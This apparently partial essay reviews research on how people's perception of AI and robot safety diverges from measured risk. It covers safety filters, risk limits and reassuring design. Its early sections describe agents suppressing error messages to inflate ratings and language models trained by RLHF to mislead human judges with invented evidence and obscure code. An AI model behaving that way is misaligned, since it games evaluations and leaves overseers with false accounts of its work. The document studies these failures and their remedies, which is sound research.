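Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an agent gets a better rating by making people overestimate its performance more. In their example, a software agent installs programs while a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean either that it didn't attempt an installation or that it hid a failure. Suppose the rater scores a failed installation −5 and an untouched system 0. If the rater sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the run scores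 −0.5. Hiding the error therefore improves the agent's rating unless the rater is suspicious enough. In the researchers' simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

They call the other failure "overjustification", when a policy does its job worse to convince raters that the job is done. A second agent installs a program that gives no message when it succeeds. If the rater doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to produce a long log, even though the rater would prefer not to read it. Similarly, a kitchen robot might hold every clean plate up to the camera and take twice as long to finish. Raters can therefore cause problems by being too suspicious as well as too trusting.

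*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls *J*_obs − *J* the evaluation error. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error is higher by enough to offset its lower true value. Policy B's error is 0.15 and policy A's is 0, so B looks better even though its true value is 0.10 lower.

The theory shows what must happen when the policy raters prefer is not the one that is actually best, but not how often this occurs. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider the second assumption optimistic, so real raters may do worse.

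### Language models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looks for this failure in language models. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used reward models based on human judgements, either general preferences between chatbot answers or judgements about this particular task. They trained another model to write short programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

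| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models' work more often after training, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The first model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test people thought of. People spent slightly longer checking the programs it wrote after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

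However, the experiment's training setup had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut short about 35% of the programming problems.

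The critics reran the general-preferences experiment with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's score no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluation. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. Cutting the passages therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why it became more misleading.

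Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the judges' information deliberately, because human judges often don't see everything in practice. If so, the experiment is an example of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, since a judge who can't check an answer can reward only how it sounds. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading when judges have the relevant text. The critics accept that the incentive to mislead exists, and say it has already caused misleading behaviour in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

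### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward actual outcomes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This works for programs with thorough tests, but many people use human ratings because they have no comparable tests.

Another approach is to account for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases in which standard RLHF failed to find the best policy. When the training algorithm was given an exact model of what the rater would believe after each observation, it found the best policy in three of the four. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

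Some preferences can't be learned from any amount of feedback. Suppose an observation is equally likely to mean event X or event Y. If X is worth 10 and Y is worth 0, the rater values the observation at 5. The rating would be the same if the values were swapped, so it can't show which event the policy should aim for. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings can't show how much people would object to the suppression.

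Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to know than simulated ones. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler step for some cases, training the reward model only on what the rater saw. Otherwise, the reward model may link a rating to details the rater never knew about. People may also see everything an agent does and still not foresee the consequences, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences before collecting feedback. A rater who saw someone step on broken glass would judge policy B differently, but the simulation would have to include the glass under the cabinet.

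Developers might also try to detect misleading work from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that works on deception that researchers trained into a model deliberately may therefore miss errors that training has made harder to spot.

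Lang and colleagues also suggest combining easily collected ratings based on a partial view with more laborious ones based on everything that happened. For the two kitchen robots, a developer could search the whole room after a random sample of runs. By a standard statistical calculation, searching after about 200 runs of each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the policies did harm in 10% and 20% of runs. If they did harm in 0.1% and 0.2% of runs, the same chance would require about 23,500 searches for each policy, so full inspection is much less practical for the rare accidents that matter most.

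## Designing systems that are safe and accepted

A policy trained only on people's ratings can earn better ratings by hiding harm. The ratings are still useful if developers use them only to choose among policies that measurements have shown to be safe enough.

### A fixed limit on risk

Let *T*(*π*) be how well a policy *π* does its task, *P*(*π*) how safe people judge it to be, and *R*(*π*) its measured risk. The design problem is then

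maximise *T*(*π*) + *wP*(*π*), subject to *R*(*π*) ≤ *R*ₘₐₓ

where *w* is the weight the designer gives to perceived safety and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest acceptable risk. The alternative is to put everything into one score:

maximise *T*(*π*) + *wP*(*π*) − *kR*(*π*)

where *k* is the penalty for each unit of risk. Suppose a developer has three policies for a delivery robot and accepts at most 3 collisions per 10,000 runs. Task performance and perceived safety are out of 100, *w* is 1 and *k* is 4.

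| Policy | Task | Perceived safety | Collisions per 10,000 runs | Single score | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 80 | 50 | 2 | 122 | Yes |
| Considerate | 74 | 70 | 2 | 136 | Yes |
| Charming | 82 | 90 | 8 | 140 | No |

The charming policy ranks highest on the single score, even though it has four times as many collisions as the considerate one. Most of the points that offset those collisions come from people's belief that the policy is safe. The fixed limit excludes the charming policy, and the considerate policy then scores higher than the brisk one, 144 to 130.

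Raising *k* above 4.67 would also reverse the result, but a policy that people find slightly more appealing could reverse it again. A very large *k* would prevent this but would make the robot give up useful work for tiny reductions in risk. A limit on risk doesn't need retuning for each new policy.

Measured risk is an estimate, so a careful developer would compare the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. By the rule of three, a policy would need 10,000 runs without a collision to meet the limit in this example. A developer who tests many policies should test the chosen one again on new runs, because some will pass by luck. The limit also applies only to the kinds of harm the developer measures.

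In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a walking robot with a similar division between safety and comfort. Coming within 0.8 metres of any obstacle counts as a safety violation, and the training limit for violations is zero. Comfort affects only the reward, which is highest when the robot keeps 1.2 metres from a person and decreases when it heads straight for something. By their definitions, a policy can be "uncomfortable but safe", but an unsafe policy can't count as comfortable.

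The training method is less strict than the definitions. It subtracts a penalty for violations, which discourages them but doesn't rule them out. The limit also covers only distance, which is one part of risk. A humanoid robot taller than 0.8 metres could keep the required distance and still fall on someone.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits until a robot reaches its minimum distance will act too late, because a moving robot can't stop instantly. A control barrier function lets the filter act sooner. It is a number, *h*, that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot that must stay half a metre from a person, *h* could be the distance between them minus 0.5. The filter allows an action only if

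*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − *α*) × *h*(now)

where *α* is between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.2, a robot 2 metres away has a margin of 1.5 metres and may use up at most 0.3 metres of it in the next step. It may then use up 0.24 of the remaining 1.2 metres, and so on, so it approaches the boundary more and more slowly without crossing it. If the policy chooses an action that breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest action that doesn't.

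The guarantee depends on the filter's prediction of the next step. A person who suddenly steps forward can reduce the margin faster than predicted. The robot must also always have an action that satisfies the rule, so *h* for a heavy robot with weak brakes must account for its stopping distance.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested whether gradual intervention feels better than sudden intervention. A conventional "last-resort" filter leaves the driver alone until the last moment at which it can still prevent a crash, then takes over completely. The new filter makes small corrections earlier. In a study of 83 people using a realistic racing simulator, the new filter made driving safer and people more satisfied than having no filter, without reducing their comfort or sense of control. It was also at least as safe as the last-resort filter, and people found it more comfortable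 and felt more in control.

Drivers can therefore feel better about a filter without losing protection. However, a barrier must generally rule out some manoeuvres that a last-resort filter would allow. Oh and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate the safety margin, so the protection depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

A filter can also guide people without overriding them. In *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions* (2019), 12 people flew a simulated drone along a virtual hallway. When they gave an unsafe command, the controls pushed their hand towards the nearest safe command. With this feedback, they flew more safely and found the task less demanding, with no loss of efficiency.

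### BarrierIK

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a limit with a penalty in robot arms that blend a person's commands with suggestions from software. Blending can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. If the person steers left of a post and the software steers right of it, the average of the two commands steers the arm into the post.

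BarrierIK applies a control barrier function after the blending, when a computer calculates the arm's joint angles. In one alternative, the score that the computer minimises includes a penalty for being near obstacles. Another alternative ignores obstacles. The researchers ran each controller 40 times in two simulated scenes without a human operator.

| Controller | Collisions per run, shelf | Collisions per run, moving obstacles |
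|---|---|---|
| Ignores obstacles | 44.1 | 13.4 |
| Penalty for being near obstacles | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| BarrierIK | 16.8 | 2.1 |

The penalty and the barrier gave similar numbers of collisions, but contacts were shorter and shallower with the barrier. The shelf counts are high partly because the researchers deliberately gave the arm a path that clipped the frame. BarrierIK still allowed some collisions because it moves in small steps and approximates the constraint at each one. A robot may therefore violate a constraint that is strict in the mathematics.

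Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket, trying each controller with and without the software's suggestions. BarrierIK without suggestions had the fewest collisions, but some people preferred BarrierIK with suggestions, and others preferred the controller that ignored obstacles and simply did what they told it. These two also got the best ratings overall, including for safety.

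The ratings and the collision counts therefore favoured different controllers. The paper's abstract reports that people felt safer with BarrierIK and suggestions, but no difference in the combined ratings was statistically significant. The study's evidence that the barrier limits contact is stronger than its evidence that people notice it.

### A drone that plans for unexpected movements

In Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, the robot plans for people who do something unexpected. If *u* is the robot's planned actions, *w* the person's movements and *J* a cost that includes getting too close, the robot looks for

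the *u* that minimises [the maximum of *J*(*u*, *w*) over possible *w*]

The method quickly finds an approximate plan, then tries random changes to improve it. Preparing for every movement a person could make might leave a robot too cautious to be useful, so the designer sets how large a departure from its prediction the robot plans for. In simulations, planning for larger departures led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

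To test the method, 24 people collected Lego bricks from around a room and built a tower while a drone circled the workspace. They spent five minutes with the new planner and five with an existing one, without knowing which was which. With the new planner, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and people rated it as safer and more attentive. The drone also completed at least as many laps on average, so the extra safety didn't visibly slow it down.

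This is the best evidence among these filters that measured and perceived safety can improve together. However, the researchers counted every approach within half a metre as a collision, so the result concerns distance, not injuries. The paper also labels its test statistics as *F* values, although the reported *p*-values fit *t* tests. The label is probably a mistake, but if it were right, the difference in safety ratings would not be significant.

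### Adjusting caution to the person

In *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction*, van Waveren and colleagues gave a drone a barrier with two settings, the drone's maximum deceleration and its minimum distance from the person. They adjusted both settings using each person's ratings, which improved perceived safety in a study with 15 people.

*Adapting to Perceived Safety within Human-Drone Interaction* (Rudling, 2022) describes a drone system that separates comfort from safety. A barrier is meant to guarantee that the drone never hits the person. Within that guarantee, a statistical model of the person's ratings sets how hard the drone may brake and how close it may come. Participants preferred their personalised flight path to two general ones. Rudling controlled participants' positions during the flights, so the experiment did not test the guarantee with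 someone who moves unexpectedly.

Developers can use a similar approach with learned policies. Dance and Choi (2020) trained a navigation policy that takes seven settings as inputs. Four cap the robot's speed and acceleration, and the other three control how strongly it avoids rushing towards people or needing emergency stops. Because the policy trained on many combinations of settings, it can switch to new ones without retraining.

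Five people answered a total of 100 questions about which of two runs better suited a robot carrying drinks in a café, and an algorithm used their answers to choose the robot's settings. The same people then preferred these settings to random ones in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. This is a fairly easy test, because random settings are a weak baseline and new customers might have other tastes. The speed caps are a useful safeguard, but an expert set the permitted range by guessing which settings would be good, not by measuring risk.

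Suresh and Martínez (2021), in *Risk-perception-aware control design under dynamic spatial risks*, go further and build human risk perception into the barrier itself. Suppose being at a certain spot near an obstacle could have several possible costs, *c*ⱼ. They use prospect theory to turn these into a perceived risk:

perceived risk = Σ *λcⱼ*^*γ* × *q*ⱼ

Here *λ* is at least 1 and makes every cost feel larger, while *γ* is between 0 and 1 and makes large costs feel smaller. The *q*ⱼ are prospect theory's decision weights. The barrier is

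*h* = *L* − perceived risk

where *L* is the most perceived risk the person will tolerate. A timid person's barrier keeps the robot far from the obstacle, and a bold person's lets it come close.

This flexibility can be dangerous. Suppose a spot has a known cost of 200, with no uncertainty, *λ* is 1 and *γ* is 0.6. The perceived risk is 200^0.6, or about 24. If *L* is 27, the barrier treats the spot as safe. In one of the paper's maps, costs range from 1 to 200 and the limit is 27, and the whole area, including the obstacle, counts as safe. The researchers tested their method only in simulation, so their results don't show that people's perceptions follow these formulas.

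A designer could avoid the danger by enforcing two barriers together, one for physical risk and one for perceived risk. A nervous person could then make the robot keep further away, but a bold person couldn't make it come closer than is physically safe. The personal parameter *ρ* in *Integrating Perceptions* needs the same protection.

### Information that people can check

When a filter blocks an action, people nearby may not understand why. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain a shield's decisions with decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions. For a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, while the first tree had only 57 nodes. This tree sorts situations by whether all, only some or none of the actions are safe enough, or whether the car has already broken the safety rule.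 A second tree explains which actions the shield allows, and a third shows what could happen if the car took a blocked action.

In one example, an agent is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second allows only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the agent keeps its speed, it will reach position 5, where even braking can't prevent a collision.

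The first tree reproduces the shield's classification exactly, so it avoids the errors of explanations that only approximate a policy. But it can't reveal a hazard that the shield's model leaves out. The researchers measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them. A passenger won't read 57 nodes in an emergency, so the trees seem more useful to an engineer or an accident investigator.

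Developers can also publish their robots' failures, as many people in Sheidlower and colleagues' study wanted. A useful entry might be "moved the pot safely in 412 of 420 runs, tipped it towards the user in 3, not tested on gas hobs". The record should include every run.

Warnings seem to work best when they interrupt people at the right moment and the problem is easy to check, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. An agent about to pay an invoice could stop and show that the account number differs from the one on the supplier's last three invoices. This would be more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

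A quicker check is also worthwhile more often. In the earlier example, a five-minute check on an agent's work was worthwhile only if a missed mistake would waste more than about ten hours. If the check took 20 seconds and worked equally well, that threshold would fall to about 42 minutes. Alerts should still be rare, or people will dismiss them by habit.

Timing also matters when a robot approaches someone. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, point out that a robot can avoid every collision and still feel unsafe, for example by greeting someone who is on the phone or reaching for an object before the person has agreed. Their humanoid robot turns its head, then its body, and speaks only after the person has paid sustained attention. In a replay of one recorded encounter, it spoke after about 10 seconds, compared with 3 for a robot that relied on a simple attention score. They have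 proposed a user study but not yet reported one. Some people may find the wait polite, while others may be unnerved by a silent robot turning to face them.

### The costs of caution

Extra caution can make a task take much longer. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 21 people worked with an automatic pilot in a flight simulator to identify ships while staying out of the range of hostile ones. Without a safety barrier, missions took 229 seconds on average, but the aircraft was likely to take damage. A standard barrier almost eliminated the damage but raised the average time by 60%, to 367 seconds.

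A third version changed *α* according to where the operator was looking. It let the aircraft approach danger zones faster when the operator watched the mission display, and became stricter when they looked away. It also almost eliminated damage, and missions took only 5% longer than without a barrier.

However, looking at a display is weak evidence of understanding it. Many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study checked faulty code and still approved it. A designer should therefore relax a barrier only as far as would be safe if the operator noticed nothing. Both barriers also occasionally failed when an operator flying at full speed chose a new destination at the edge of a danger zone, because the computer could not find an action that satisfied the rule.

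Caution can also create hazards. With moving obstacles, BarrierIK's joint movements were about 60% jerkier than those of the controller with a penalty, which could matter if the arm is holding hot soup. A car that brakes for every possible obstacle is also more likely to be hit from behind. The risk limit should include such harm. Otherwise, the designer may make the robot safer by one measure while increasing other risks.

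People may also take more risks around a machine that seems safe, which road-safety researchers call risk compensation. Expected harm is roughly

number of close encounters × chance of injury in each

Suppose a filter cuts the chance of injury each time a person comes close to the robot by 60%. If people then come close twice as often, the total harm still falls by 20%. If they come close two and a half times as often, the benefit disappears. If a friendly voice makes people come close twice as often and nothing else changes, the total harm doubles.

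The experiments above provide little evidence of how large this effect is. Participants in the drone study spent five minutes with each planner, and the flight missions lasted only a few minutes. People probably need longer to change their habits. Developers should therefore keep measuring risk after deployment, when users have had time to become careless. The effect may be smaller for a filter that people don't notice, since they have less reason to change their behaviour.

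### The dispute over reassurance

The case for reassuring people is that a safe system prevents harm only if they use it. Suppose one driverless car prevents 80% of crashes, but people use it for only 10% of trips. If the trips are otherwise alike, it prevents 8% of all crashes. A car that prevents only 60% of crashes, but that people use for half their trips, prevents 30%. Reassurance also spares people needless stress.

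The same argument counts against a risk limit so strict that it keeps a useful machine off the market while people go on using something worse.

The case against reassurance is that shaping people's feelings separately from the facts is manipulation. A gentle voice or a friendly face can make people accept a machine without giving them any reason to, and the maker of a dangerous robot can use the same features. If every maker does so, people lose a cue they might have used to judge safety, and the safest makers gain no advantage from being safe. Bystanders may also be put at risk because someone else accepted a machine that seemed pleasant.

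Defenders of reassuring design can reply that no design is neutral, since a robot has to move at some speed and hold its arm somewhere, and that choosing the less frightening option is ordinary courtesy. That seems right when people see the feature as a comfort, but it is less convincing when they take it as evidence of safety, like the person in Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment who assumed that a crouching robot would detect them in time.

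The uptake argument is a good reason to help people accept safe machines, but it doesn't justify every way of doing so. If a clear safety record and a soothing voice would persuade equally many people to use a safe machine, the record is better, because it would persuade fewer people than the voice if the machine were dangerous. The choice is harder when only the voice works, because using it might save lives but would also make people easier to mislead next time.

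### A test for designers

A designer can ask whether a measure also improves people's ability to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. To find out, researchers could show people videos or simulations of both, with and without the measure, and ask which they would use. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a suitable score:

*d*′ = *z*(share who accept the safe system) − *z*(share who accept the unsafe one)

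The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means people are better at telling the systems apart, whether they are cautious or bold overall. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Accept the safe system | Accept the unsafe system | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Soothing voice | 69% | 50% | 0.5 |
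| Full record of failures | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

The voice and the record persuade equally many users to accept the safe system, so a company that tested only its own safe product would see no difference between them. The difference appears only when the test includes an unsafe system, which most studies of acceptance leave out.

Some earlier experiments come close to this test. Showing people a policy's critical states would probably do well on it, since doing so helped them tell two driving policies apart. Shefin and colleagues' display of values without a graph would probably do badly, although it would have done well in a survey of users' confidence.

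The same reasoning applies to motion. An early swerve is evidence that a robot has detected someone, but a robot can crouch or speak softly even if its sensors don't work. Legible motion is stronger evidence than a crouch or a soft voice but weaker than an early swerve, since a designer can also use it to deceive.

A measure that fails the test may still be worth having. Letting people choose a larger gap between themselves and the robot makes them more comfortable and needn't mislead anyone, as long as the robot meets its risk limit at every setting they can choose. A designer can also turn some comforting cues into evidence of safety. For example, if a robot lowers its arm only while its person detector is working and raises it when the detector fails, people can tell from its posture whether the detector is working. They would have to learn what the posture means, and another maker could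 copy it without connecting it to a detector, so the cue would need an enforced common standard.
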